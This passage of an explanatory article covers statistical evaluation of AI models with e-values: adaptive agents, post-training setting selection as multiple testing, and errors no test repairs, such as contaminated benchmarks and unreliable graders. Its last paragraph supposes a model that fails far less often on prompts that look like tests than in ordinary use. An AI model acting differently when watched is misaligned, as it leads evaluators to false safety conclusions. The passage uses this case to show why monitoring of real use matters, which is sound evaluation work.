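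An agent that reacts to its own results creates an unusual dependence, because an earlier e-value can affect whether a later change is good or bad. In an example from Cho and colleagues, an agent makes a good change, but in one case out of ten the experiment raises a false alarm with e = 10, and the agent then adds a harmful fix. The true pattern is now "good, then bad". If the analyst combines the e-values differently for each possible pattern, and tests this one with the first e-value alone, she wrongly rules it out. Her 90% confidence set then misses the true pattern 14.5% of the time, when it should miss at most 10% of the time. If she uses the same weights for every pattern, it misses only 4.5% of the time.

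### Choosing settings after training

Developers also adjust a trained model's settings, such as the wording of its instructions or the strictness of a safety filter. They usually try many settings and keep the one with the lowest measured failure rate. Suppose 20 settings each have a true failure rate of 5%, and each gets 200 test runs. The lowest measured rate will then be 2.5% or less about 72% of the time.

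Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, treat hyperparameter selection as a multiple-testing problem. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true risk exceeds a tolerated limit. A developer may use any setting whose null hypothesis she rejects after correcting for the number of settings. The correction can control either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, for instance with e-BH.

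If all the test data are already available, p-values are enough. E-processes let the developer stop testing poor settings early and use more labels on promising ones. She can also use cheap labels from another model, with a small set of reliable labels to correct their bias. The approach may reject no null hypothesis, which leaves her with no approved setting, whereas ordinary tuning always returns one.

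### What no test repairs

All these guarantees apply to the prompts, graders and conditions used in the evaluation. They bound the error due to chance, and more runs do not reduce the other errors described below.

**Unrepresentative prompts.** Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of English prompts and 20% of prompts in other languages, which make up a tenth of real use. Its overall failure rate is 2.45%, but an English-only evaluation can correctly show a failure rate below 1% on English prompts. Gao and colleagues limit their claims to the benchmark they ran.

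A finite pool of questions limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate a system's performance in real use, even if the pool is a perfectly random sample of that use. The method in *CELEUS* widens the interval to allow for the difference between the pool and the population it came from. If half of a 5% error allowance goes to this step, a pool of 1,000 questions adds about 4.7 percentage points to each side of the interval, even if the evaluator grades every question. A pool of 10,000 adds about 1.5 points.

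**Contaminated benchmarks.** A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training. If it has memorised a third of them and gets 70% of the others right, it scores 80%. Repeated runs narrow the interval around 80%, but the model's accuracy on new questions is 70%.

**Unreliable graders.** If a grader marks 2% of good answers as failures, a model that never fails appears to fail 2% of the time. The e-value from the bet on 3% in the failure-rate example then reaches 20 after roughly 1,500 runs. A grader that misses two out of three failures makes a 3% failure rate look like 1%, which the test will seldom reject however many runs there are. Cho and colleagues point out that labels from a language model can make confidence intervals invalid even when most of the labels are right. Expert grades for a sample of the answers can correct this bias if the experts are reliable.

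**Models that behave differently when tested.** Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts that look like tests and 3% of those in ordinary use. Using test prompts, an evaluator can reject the null hypothesis that it fails at least 1% of the time, but her conclusion is correct only for test conditions. She needs data from ordinary use to detect the difference. An e-process suits this monitoring, which has no planned end, but she still needs a grader who can recognise a failure without knowing the correct answer in advance.
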